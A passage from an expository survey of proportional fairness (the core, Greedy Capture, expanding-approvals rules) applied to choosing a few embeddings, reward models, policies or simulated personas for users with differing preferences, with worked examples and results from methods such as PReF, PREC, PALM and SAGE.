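The first remedy is to train an embedding on such triplets. Blair and colleagues generated opinions on about 2,000 political and social issues, rewrote them in the same two ways, and trained each model to place an opinion closer to its paraphrase than to the other rewrite. They prove that on data where similar wording goes with disagreement, giving wording less weight reduces the expected error. They stopped training early because a fully trained model would learn to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement. The best model needed only 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes of training on one GPU.

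The second remedy leaves the embedding unchanged and uses votes on the topic in question to learn a linear map L, which reduces each text's embedding to 20 numbers. Utility is then the negative squared distance between the reduced vectors, as in the ideal-point model.

| Embedding | Natural triplets, before | Natural, after | Harder triplets, before | Harder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL, tuned | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
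| e5-large-v2, tuned | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large, tuned | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base, tuned | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| sentence-T5-XL, map learned from votes | 65.2% | 77.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% |

Tuning gave much larger gains on the artificial triplets than on natural ones, but two of the tuned models still did worse than guessing on the artificial ones. The tuned sentence-T5-XL was the best of the compared embeddings on eight of the 11 datasets. However, tuning lowered its accuracy from 69.7% to 65.9% on chatbot personalisation, the topic closest to choosing model variants, and from 69.2% to 61.9% on a conversation about universal basic income, though that conversation has only 15 participants.

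The votes helped more. About 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough for the learned map to outperform the tuned embedding. The map also did well on the harder triplets without being trained on any of them, so the original embedding must already have contained information about stance. A provider would therefore probably gain more from collecting some ratings of actual responses than from looking for a better general-purpose embedding.

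Blair and colleagues also used the map to test the ideal-point model. Replacing the distance with a dot product left accuracy on natural triplets at 77.9% but reduced it to 73.3% on the harder ones. Using separate maps for the participant's text and the statement had a similar effect. A nonlinear map did worse on both kinds of triplet. These results support distance as a description of preferences, but mainly on text that a language model wrote for the purpose.

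An accuracy of 77.6% still leaves more than a fifth of the comparisons wrong. GPT-4o classified 913 of the tuned model's errors and attributed 61% to similar wording and 20.5% to too little information in the participant's own text. One short comment may not contain enough information for any embedding to place the person who wrote it.

The triplets also test only the order of one person's preferences. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown absolute distances to be calibrated, though similarity in the improved spaces follows participants' numerical ratings more closely. Their experiments therefore support using these spaces for the exact core more than for a guarantee that depends on ratios or on comparisons between people. Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

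### Placing a user from a few comparisons

Another way to find a user's position is to skip the text and fit a vector to the user's choices. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a handful of basic reward functions and gives each user non-negative weights that add up to 1. A user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of the basic functions' rewards. The method learns the functions and weights together from many users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights. With five basic functions, it has only five weights to estimate, so a few comparisons can give a useful estimate.

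PReF, the method introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of weighted sum but allows any weights and chooses its questions adaptively. After each answer, it asks about the pair of responses whose comparison it can predict with the least certainty. It needs 10 to 20 answers to estimate a user's weights. With simulated users, five answers were enough to do better than a standard reward model. In a test with real people, participants preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

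These methods predict choices, and the distances between their user vectors may mean very little. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that multiplying all the user vectors by an invertible matrix leaves every prediction unchanged if the basic reward functions are adjusted to compensate. Suppose three users have weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second user is closer to the first than the third is. If we multiply every first weight by 10 and divide the first basic reward by 10, all the rewards stay the same, but the second user is now at (10, 0) and the third is closer. PReF penalises long user vectors, but it does this to keep training stable, which gives no reason to think that the resulting distances match differences in taste. Since these changes don't affect the rewards, a provider can instead compare users by the scores they would give to the same set of responses.

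The vectors don't have length 1 either, so the formula d² = 2 − 2r doesn't apply directly. Rescaling a user's vector doesn't change the order of the user's preferences. Doubling it, for example, doubles every difference in reward, which only makes the user's choices more predictable. But rescaling the response vectors can change that order, as in the example with (1, 0) and (3, 0).

A method called PAL avoids the conversion by using ideal points from the start. Bose and colleagues describe a version that represents each user's ideal point as a blend of a few prototypes and scores each response by its squared distance from that point in a learned space.

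A user's position estimated from ten answers is uncertain, whichever method produces it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) extends reward factorisation to account for this uncertainty. If a user's estimated position in Euclidean space is off by ε, each of that user's distances is off by at most ε.

### A fair selection in the wrong space

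Errors in the distances can make a fair selection worthless. Suppose 30 of 90 users write formally, 30 casually and 30 tersely. In each group, 20 users hold one opinion and 10 hold the opposite one. The provider can offer three variants, so the quota is 30 users. Its embedding places different styles at least 10 apart and opposite opinions in the same style 1 apart. The provider selects one variant in each style, and all three express the majority opinion, so none expresses the opinion of the other 30 users.

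In the embedding, this selection is in the exact core. Only the 30 users with the minority opinion have a positive loss, and no variant could be less than 1 away from users of two different styles, so at most 10 users could agree on a rival. But if the users care only about opinion, the 30 minority users have a loss of 1, which any variant that matches their opinion would reduce to 0. They meet the quota, so they block the selection for every α.

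Things can't go this wrong if the errors are limited to a constant factor. Let e be the estimated distance and d the true one, and suppose that for every user i and variant c

a · d(i, c) ≤ e(i, c) ≤ b · d(i, c).

Let D = b/a. If a selection is in the α-core for the estimated distances, it is in the αD-core for the true ones. To see this, take any rival y and any group that meets the quota. Some member i has a selected variant x with e(i, x) ≤ α · e(i, y). Therefore

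d(i, x) ≤ e(i, x)/a ≤ α · e(i, y)/a ≤ α · (b/a) · d(i, y).

The constants a and b can differ between users as long as their ratio never exceeds D. In general, the bound can't be improved. If every user is actually D times closer to the rival than to the selected variant, but the estimated distances are equal, the selection passes the audit at α = 1 even though every user would gain by a factor of D from switching to the rival.

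For rewards, the shortfall can grow by a factor of α²D². If a rival would give everyone a reward of 0.95, the guarantee at α = 2 falls from 0.80 when D = 1 to 0.55 when D = 1.5.

In the example with writing styles, no D exists, because users who share an opinion but not a style are truly at distance 0 from the same variants and the estimates put some of these at least 10 away. More generally, a constant factor is a demanding assumption for very short distances. If each estimate can instead be off by a fixed amount ε in either direction, the same steps give

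d(i, x) ≤ α · d(i, y) + (α + 1) · ε.

This bound says little about groups whose rival is almost perfect, but it is still useful for groups with a large complaint.

The provider's estimates may also be completely wrong for a few users. If the bound holds for all but m users, the guarantee still covers every group that exceeds the quota by at least m, because such a group contains a full quota of users with good estimates. With 1,000 users and five variants, the quota is 200, so if 50 users are badly misplaced, the guarantee still covers groups of at least 250.

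Triplet accuracy doesn't reveal D. An embedding could put every user's preferences in the right order and still distort the distances by any factor.

### Guarantees from rankings alone

If the provider trusts the order of each user's preferences but not the distances, it can ignore the distances altogether. Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2023), in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*, study a provider that sees only each user's ranking of the variants, from closest to furthest. Many different sets of distances could produce the same rankings, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. They use a version of the Expanding Approvals Rule, an existing voting rule, which works much like Greedy Capture:

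1. Start with t = 1. Each unserved user approves the first t variants in their ranking.
2. As soon as a quota of unserved users approves the same unopened variant, open it and mark those users as served.
3. When no variant has enough approvals, increase t by 1 and continue.
4. If places remain at the end, fill them with any variants.

Kalayci and colleagues proved that the result is always in the α-core for α = (5 + √41)/2, or about 5.71. They also showed that no deterministic method that uses only rankings can guarantee a factor below 2 + √5, or about 4.24. In 2025, Kellerhals and Peters gave a short proof that the same rule achieves this bound. The proof also covers the Droop quota.

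Suppose a group that meets the quota wants an unopened variant y, and let i be the member who ranks y lowest, at rank t. Once the threshold reaches t, every unserved member of the group approves y. If nobody in the group had been served by then, the rule would have opened y. Since y is unopened, some member j must have an open variant x among their top t choices.

All of i's first t variants are at most d(i, y) from i. Going by way of y and i, each of them is at most d(j, y) + 2d(i, y) from j. So j has at least t variants within that distance, and j's own first t, which include x, must be at least as close:

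d(j, x) ≤ d(j, y) + 2d(i, y).

User i can reach x by way of y and j, so

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x) ≤ 3d(i, y) + 2d(j, y).

If z = d(i, y)/d(j, y), then moving to y helps j by a factor of at most 1 + 2z and i by a factor of at most 3 + 2/z. The smaller bound is largest when the two are equal, at z = (1 + √5)/2, where both are 2 + √5.

This is a weak guarantee in terms of rewards. If a rival would give every member a reward of 0.95, the guarantee ensures only that at least one member gets about 0.10 or more, compared with 0.71 when the provider knows the distances. Greedy Capture with distorted distances has a factor of 2.4142 · D, so rankings give the better worst-case guarantee once D exceeds about 1.75.

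Using only rankings can even lead to a better selection than using distances. Kalayci and Kempe (2026), in *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation*, give an example with four users at 0, 4, 8 and 12, two variants to choose, and candidates at 3, 6 and roughly 9 (say 8.9). SEAR, which uses distances, first opens 6 because the users at 4 and 8 are both within 2 of it. This uses up their budgets, and SEAR later opens 8.9 with the budgets of the users at 0 and 12. The Expanding Approvals Rule, which uses only rankings, immediately opens 3 and 8.9 because the users at 0 and 4 rank 3 first and the users at 8 and 12 rank 8.9 first, so everyone gets their favourite. Kalayci and Kempe also prove that the rule satisfies 3-mPJR, so rankings are enough to guarantee large groups several variants, up to a factor of 3 in distance.

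Rankings aren't enough for every objective, however. For *k*-center, *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (2025) explains that no algorithm using only rankings can guarantee a largest loss within a bounded factor of the minimum. For example, a provider might have to place three variants at the points of four users, who form two pairs very far from each other. One pair has to share a variant, and the provider can't tell from the rankings which pair is closer together. If the provider guesses wrong, the largest loss can be any number of times higher than necessary. The paper therefore lets the algorithm ask for some of the actual distances. The core doesn't require these distances, because it never compares one user's loss with another's.

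All these results assume that the rankings come from some set of distances. The English and Spanish readers from earlier show that this assumption can fail if each user's own point must also be a variant. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee for groups of 32 quotas doesn't need distances. Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, reduce the 32 to 6.24, but 6.24 quotas is still more than the whole population if the provider offers six variants or fewer.

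The other result may be more useful for small k. It allows the selection to be drawn by lottery, and each possible selection covers only some of the users. Every user has at least a 63% chance of being covered, and no more than two quotas of the covered users would all prefer the same alternative variant.

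## Choosing reward models and policies

Once a provider has estimated its users' preferences, it could run Greedy Capture on them. Researchers who train small sets of reward models or policies have generally optimised other objectives. Several methods maximise an average over users. Others try to cover every possible preference, however many users hold it, and one matches the share of people who prefer each response. A quota of users can block the results of all these methods, but how much those users would gain by switching varies greatly from method to method.

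### One reward model per cluster

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed fitting k reward models to n users and assigning each user to the one that best predicts their choices. The reward models r₁, …, rₖ maximise

(1/n) · Σᵢ max { Lᵢ(r₁), …, Lᵢ(rₖ) },

where Lᵢ(r) is the log-likelihood of user i's choices, meaning the logarithm of the probability that reward model r gives to them. The provider then trains one policy against each reward model.

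If a user's loss is −Lᵢ for the best of the k models, this objective minimises the average loss, as k-median does with distances. The resemblance to k-means is even closer. Suppose all users compare the same two kinds of response, and user i chooses the first kind with probability pᵢ. If the reward model predicts a probability of q, the user's expected loss per comparison is

−pᵢ · ln q − (1 − pᵢ) · ln(1 − q).

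The best q for a cluster is the average of its members' pᵢ, just as k-means puts each centre at the average position of its users.

The objective therefore has the same weakness as k-means. Suppose we choose three reward models for 90 users. Thirty users choose the first kind of response 50% of the time, thirty choose it 60% of the time, fifteen choose it 5% of the time, and fifteen choose it 95% of the time. The average likelihood is highest when the two groups of thirty share a model that predicts 55%. The thirty users at 50% meet the quota of 30, and a model of their own would predict their choices better, so they can block this selection in the exact core.

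But their expected loss would fall only from 0.698 to 0.693 per comparison, a factor of 1.007. The remaining 0.693 comes from the users' own inconsistency, which no model could remove. If the provider subtracts it, the loss falls from 0.005 to 0, and the same thirty users block for every α. A provider that audits with likelihoods therefore has to decide what counts as a loss of zero, as it does when it knows rewards only up to a constant.

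Park and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward users lose by sharing policies. The bound reflects a trade-off, since using more clusters leaves less data for each reward model but makes the users within each cluster more similar. But it covers only the total loss over all users. A total loss of 9 across 90 users could mean 0.1 for each user, or 0.3 for each of 30 users and none for the rest.

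*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* tried the method on 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A shared reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 52.1% of held-out comparisons. With two clusters, the clusters' separate models scored 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper doesn't give the shared model's accuracy for each cluster, so we can't tell whether both clusters gained.

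### Robots and recommendations

*Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies* (2024) makes the limit on the number of policies an explicit part of the problem and handles up to a thousand different reward functions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give a regulatory reason for such a limit. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which a manufacturer could hardly repeat for each user's own policy.

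Their method, PREC, learns from short recordings of a robot's movements, which each user labels good or bad. It first trains an encoder on everybody's recordings without the labels, so that labelling mistakes can't affect this stage. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own users' labels, and also on everyone else's with a small weight ν.

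The small weight ν on labels from users outside a cluster keeps the cluster's reward model from overfitting when the cluster has only a few users. It also pulls the reward models of small clusters towards the preferences of the rest of the population. If there are 30 users with equally many labels and ν is 0.05, outside users supply 9% of the total weight for a cluster of ten but 31% for a cluster of three.

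Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, with simulated users who each weighted three features of the movement, such as stability and energy use. They compared methods by silhouette score, which measures how well clusters are separated and is at most 1. With 30 users and five clusters, PREC scored 0.54, ordinary k-means 0.22, and the best alternative to PREC 0.27. With two clusters, PREC's score was only slightly higher than the best alternative's, at 0.64 compared with 0.62.

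They compared the policies by users' average score, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean. When the labels had no errors, PREC with three or five policies scored higher than every alternative on all three measures in all four environments. The alternatives included a single shared policy and methods that personalise for each user, which had too few labels to work well. PREC's advantage largely persisted when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

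A good score for the worst-off 30% doesn't guarantee that the chosen policies are in the core. With three policies and 30 users, the quota is ten, while the worst-off 30% are nine people. Those nine may want different things and have no alternative they all prefer, while ten users with middling scores could all prefer the same unchosen policy.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) also clusters users but trains only one policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The personalised version instead compares each reward with the past average for the user's cluster. A response with a reward of 0.5 counts as a success if that average is 0.3 and as a failure if it is 0.8.

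The table shows the results when a model had to predict which film a user would watch next:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate averages for each cluster within a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| A hidden preference variable for each user | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The third method improved the average but nearly doubled the gap. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain from personalised GRPO, so the gain depends on sensible clusters.

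The quota doesn't apply here, because the single policy takes each user's profile as input and users don't compete for places. The gap between clusters is still useful evidence about fairness, but only for the groups that k-means happened to form.

### Portfolios

Another approach is to choose a set that covers every preference users might have, without considering the actual users. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) studies problems such as where to open pharmacies when the planner has many possible objectives. It calls a set of solutions a portfolio if, for every objective in some class, at least one of the solutions is nearly the best possible.

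A portfolio can be much smaller than the set of all reasonable compromises. To adapt one of their examples, suppose policies trade helpfulness for harmlessness one for one, so the two average rewards always add to 1. No policy beats another on both, which leaves infinitely many compromises. But if users only care about a weighted sum of the two rewards, the two extreme policies are enough for everybody. A user who puts a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness does best with the entirely helpful policy, and a user with equal weights is equally happy with every policy.

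Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, built portfolios of policies for a decision-maker who doesn't know whether to maximise people's average reward, the lowest reward or something in between. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/a), where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest, and a is the fraction of the best achievable welfare that the portfolio must guarantee. For a health programme with a limited budget for contacting patients, a portfolio of three policies guaranteed 60% of the best achievable welfare under every measure in this range. The programme would still use one policy for everybody, so patients couldn't each choose the policy that suited them.

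In Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, the portfolio is a menu of language models for users with different priorities. There are d reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A user's weights w₁, …, w_d are non-negative and add up to 1, and the value of policy π to this user is

J_w(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Rᵢ(π) − f(π),

where Rᵢ(π) is the policy's average reward from model i and f(π) is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For every possible set of weights, the portfolio must contain a policy whose value is at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value, minus δ.

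The algorithm, PALM, starts by building a grid of weights from a list of values. The list contains 0 and then rises from a small number s to 1, growing by a constant factor at each step. Even spacing would work badly for small weights. With steps of 0.1, for example, a user at (0.95, 0.05) may be matched to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. The list jumps from 0 to s because keeping every weight within a fixed percentage would require endlessly finer steps near zero. To build the grid, PALM sets one weight to 1, tries every combination of listed values for the others, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

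Training a policy for every grid point would take far too much computation, so PALM next performs what Kim and colleagues call a lazy search. For each grid point, it tracks the value of the best policy trained so far and an upper limit on the value any policy could reach. It trains a new policy only where the gap between the two is too large.

Averaging gives one such limit. A policy's value at equal weights is halfway between its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If no policy can exceed 4 at (1, 0) or 6 at (0, 1), then none can exceed 5 at (0.5, 0.5). A policy that already reaches 4.8 there is within 4% of the best possible, so PALM can skip that point.

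Finally, PALM prunes the portfolio. At each step, it keeps the policy that is good enough for the most grid points not yet covered by a kept policy. Once every point is covered, it discards the remaining policies.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/s))^(d−1)

policies, where μ controls the percentage error and ε is at most 2μ. For μ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this allows about 560 policies for two reward models and 86 million for four. In their experiments, the portfolios were tiny by comparison:

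| Task | Reward models used | Grid points | Policies trained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM (brevity and helpfulness) | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

HelpSteer has 19 reward dimensions. Kim and colleagues ran PALM on four that overlapped little, and the resulting five policies did only moderately worse when tested on weightings of all 19. For a given number of policies, the worst shortfall was generally smaller with PALM than with evenly spaced or random weights, although PALM involved training more policies and then selecting from them. Replacing the pruning step with k-means or k-center generally made the result worse.

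PALM's goal resembles k-center's, but it covers every conceivable user, not only the actual ones. If the guarantee holds, no user can gain more than δ plus ε times their best possible value by switching to another policy. This includes users with very rare preferences, to whom the core guarantees nothing.

This disregard for group size is a drawback for large groups. If 90% of users have identical weights, PALM may still offer them a policy that is only nearly the best. They would all prefer one trained for exactly those weights, so they could block the portfolio, which would then not be in the exact core. PALM also determines the number of policies from the tolerances. A provider that can't offer that many has to accept a larger ε or δ for everybody, even if the extra policy needed to keep the smaller tolerances would serve almost nobody.

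### Close weights, small losses

Users with similar weights can share a policy without losing much. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this, and the simplest case has a short proof. Let v and w be two sets of weights that differ by at most t in every coordinate, and let π_v and π_w be the best policies for them. Let R be the largest value of |R₁(π)| + … + |R_d(π)| over all policies π.

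For any policy π, the penalty f(π) cancels when we compare its values to the two users:

|J_v(π) − J_w(π)| = |Σᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ) · Rᵢ(π)| ≤ t · R.

Applying this twice, and using the fact that π_w is the best policy for w, gives

J_v(π_w) ≥ J_w(π_w) − tR ≥ J_w(π_v) − tR ≥ J_v(π_v) − 2tR.

So user v loses at most 2tR by taking the policy trained for w. With two rewards between 0 and 1, R is at most 2. If the weights differ by 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2.

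This makes distances between weights useful for clustering. The largest coordinate difference between two sets of weights obeys the triangle inequality, so a provider can run Greedy Capture on users' weights. Suppose an unchosen policy's weights are within 0.01 of those of every member of a group that meets the quota. Then at least one member's weights are within 0.0242 of a chosen policy's. With two rewards, that member loses at most about 0.1.

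The reward loss can't be used as the distance because it breaks the triangle inequality. In the example where the two rewards always add up to 1, a user who cares only about helpfulness loses nothing under the entirely helpful policy. A user who weights the two rewards equally loses nothing under either the entirely helpful policy or the entirely harmless one. If these losses were distances, the first user would be at distance 0 from the helpful policy, which would be at distance 0 from the second user, who would be at distance 0 from the harmless policy. The triangle inequality would then put the first user at distance 0 from the harmless policy, but that user loses 1 under it, the maximum possible.

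The usual penalty on the policy doesn't solve the problem. This penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the provider can choose any policy at all, user v's loss from policy π_w works out to exactly

β · KL(π_w ‖ π_v).

KL divergence is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In an example with one prompt and two possible responses, the ideal policies of users A, B and C give the first response 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. C loses 1.61β under A's policy, while A loses only 0.64β under C's. C loses 0.14β under B's policy and B loses 0.51β under A's, which together is less than half of C's loss under A's policy.

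Greedy Capture's 1 + √2 guarantee doesn't apply to reward losses, but a provider can still use these losses to check whether a set of variants is in the exact core.

Distances between weights also have a weakness, because equal steps in weight can have very unequal effects on behaviour. On the Safety Alignment task, Kim and colleagues asked three evenly spaced policies whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with weights (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same response as the one with weights (0, 1). PALM instead chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30) for its third policy, whose response clearly differed from the other two. A group that wanted (0.5, 0.5) might have a complaint if distance is measured between weights, yet notice no difference in practice.

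### Matching the share of people who prefer each response

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) questions whether users form stable clusters. Preferences depend on context, and two people who match on every recorded trait may still disagree sharply. The paper's method therefore doesn't require a record of who made which comparison.

It trains an ensemble of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this weight and this share, averaged over pairs, is at most ε.

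A small ensemble can be close to perfectly calibrated. Suppose we draw k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some ensemble of 25 reward models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the exact shares are known.

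In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model at a time. Each new model learns to predict the remaining error, and they then adjust the weights of all the models. They compared these ensembles with the best conceivable single model that always sides with the majority. If 70% of people prefer a response, this single model is off by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09, while two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can match the share exactly. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models beat the best single model, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

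A calibrated ensemble can still serve groups badly. Suppose half of 100 users want a formal answer to one prompt and a long answer to another, while the other half want an informal answer and a short one. An ensemble could give equal weight to two reward models, one favouring formal and short answers and the other informal and long ones. Each option then has 50% support in both the ensemble and the population, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. But each model gets one of the two preferences wrong for every user. With two places, either half of the users meets the quota and would prefer a model that gets both preferences right. If loss is the number of wrong preferences, that model would reduce their loss from one to zero, so they can block for every α.

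A better training method couldn't rule this out using the same data, because the pair of models that suits everyone perfectly produces the same shares as the pair that suits nobody. To guarantee the core, a provider needs to know which comparisons came from the same person.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. This could keep extreme views out of the ensemble, but it could exclude those of a large minority too. In the strictest version of their theorem, a model is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random person is more than twice the lowest achievable rate plus 3√ε. Suppose a quarter of users disagree with everyone else on every comparison. The majority's model then disagrees with a random person 25% of the time, and the minority's model 75%. The minority's model is an outlier if ε is below about 0.007,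 even though a quarter of users is a Hare quota when there are four places.

How much the core matters also depends on how the provider uses the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting users pick a policy, showing them every policy's answer, merging the answers into one, or drawing a policy at random according to the weights. The core fits when users pick. With random draws, a user gets the best-fitting policy only some of the time, so the relevant loss is an average over the ensemble.

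### A hundred users and four policies

Suppose a provider can offer four policies to 100 users who weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Thirty users set their weight on helpfulness at 0.9, thirty at 0.7, thirty at 0.5 and ten at 0.05. They all put the rest of their weight on harmlessness. The provider can train a policy for any weight, and a user's loss is the difference between their own weight and the nearest policy's. The Hare quota is 25 users and the Droop quota is 21.

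Without data on its users, the provider might space the policies evenly, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The thirty users at 0.5 then have a loss of 1/6, which a policy at 0.5 would reduce to zero. They meet the quota, so they block this menu for every α. The users at 0.7 and 0.9 can block it too, though their losses are only 1/30 and 1/10.

Greedy Capture opens 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 at radius 0, because thirty users share each of these points. The ten remaining users are too few to open a policy, and the ball around 0.5 reaches them at radius 0.45. The provider could use the one remaining place for these ten users, which would leave nobody with any loss, but the core doesn't require this. If the provider puts the fourth policy at 0.6, where nobody needs it, only the ten users have any loss, and they are too few to block under either quota.

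The losses in weight don't tell us how much reward is at stake. Suppose the best policies have average rewards h for helpfulness and g for harmlessness with h² + g² = 1, and there is no penalty. The table shows what each user gets from the best policy on the menu, as a percentage of the most that any policy could give them:

| Policies | Users at 0.9 | Users at 0.7 | Users at 0.5 | Users at 0.05 |
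|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the first two menus, only the first meets a portfolio's tolerance of 10%, and only the second is in the core. The first seems better for these users, since thirty people lose about 5% under it, while ten people lose about 26% under the second. The third menu satisfies both standards, but the provider can only find it by looking at where the users are and then filling the spare place sensibly. PALM might not space its policies evenly, but it would choose the same ones if all 100 users were at 0.5.

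Clustering does well in this case. With four groups and four places, k-means on the weights selects the third menu. Clustered training would also select it, given enough data to tell the groups apart. Four reward models with weights of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% would also be perfectly calibrated.

With three places, k-means keeps a policy for the ten users and makes two of the groups of thirty share one. Merging the groups at 0.9 and 0.7, for example, adds 0.6 to the total squared loss, while merging the ten users at 0.05 with the group at 0.5 adds 1.52. The Droop quota is now 26, so each group of thirty is entitled to its own policy and the ten users lose theirs. Under the Hare quota of 34, no single group is large enough to be entitled to a policy, and the k-means selection is in the exact core.

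### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested whether a set of k reward models or policies is in the core. The closest is *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025), which tests a single policy that writes statements on behalf of a group. The policy chooses among possible statements at random, and each person's utility from a statement is the probability that a language model representing them would write it.

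In their version of the core, a coalition controls a share of the probability instead of one of k places. Let Uᵢ(p) be person i's expected utility when the policy draws statements with probabilities p. A coalition S of the n people can block p if there are other probabilities p′ with

(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every i in S,

and at least one member strictly gains. A quarter of the population can therefore block if a quarter of the probability, used as its members wish, would serve them better than the whole policy does.

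Unlike the core for k places, this one always contains a solution that is easy to describe. Let p* maximise the product of everyone's utilities. At the maximum, moving slightly towards any other p′ can't increase the sum of the logarithms, which implies

Σᵢ Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p*) ≤ n.

If a coalition S could block p*, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

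Blair and Larson checked this on randomly generated preferences over 81 statements, each made of four tokens with three options per token. For every coalition, they used a linear program to compute the largest factor by which all its members could gain. No coalition could improve on the policy that maximises the product, but coalitions could block both a uniformly random policy and one that always writes the statement with the highest total utility. The highest-total policy fails this proportional test because it maximises average utility, though the experiment was a toy problem with no real users.

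Researchers could easily add the same kind of check to existing work on several policies. PREC's simulated users have known preferences, so for each unchosen policy a researcher could count how many users would score higher with it. On HelpSteer, PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five, so the six or seven it discarded could serve as rivals. With weights for 1,000 real users, estimated from their comparisons, an auditor would need about 12,000 weighted sums to find out whether a quota of those users would prefer the same discarded policy to all five that PALM kept.

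## Choosing simulated people, personas and principles

Two recent AI projects do use proportional clustering directly, but they choose simulated people and written principles instead of policies. The first concerns contested questions, such as whether a country should have mandatory military service. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, argue that the main danger with such questions is that a model steers people towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. They propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), in which the model consults simulated people before it answers:

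1. It picks a population that suits the prompt, such as the user's country. The user may be able to change this choice.
2. It asks simulated members of that population for their views in their own words.
3. It combines their answers into one response, and shows whom it consulted and how representative the result is.

Each simulated person is a language model with information about one individual. Asking 1,000 of them about every prompt would be slow and expensive, and their answers would take up too much of the context window of the model that combines them. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore study how to choose a small number, such as ten. The combining model uses all ten answers together, so a large group has good reason to want several of the ten, which makes mPJR+ a more suitable guarantee than the core. Their work covers only this choice, so the model could still leave out a minority's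 point when it combines the answers.

### Rewards in place of distances

Kraiczy and colleagues assume that each person has a reward function that scores every possible answer to the prompt. Their condition, reward PJR+, restates mPJR+ in terms of these scores. For any unselected answer c and any group of at least ℓ quotas, if c gives every member a reward of at least t, then the selection must contain at least ℓ answers that each give a reward of at least t to some member.

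With 1,000 people and ten places, the quota is 100. If 300 people would each get at least 0.8 from an unselected answer, three of the selected answers must each give at least 0.8 to one of the 300.

The Reward Expanding Approvals Rule (REAR) always finds such a selection. It keeps the budgets of the Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule (SEAR) but replaces the growing balls with a reward threshold that starts above every reward and gradually falls. A person approves every answer that gives them a reward at or above the threshold. The rule selects an answer as soon as the people who approve it can together pay its price of n/k.

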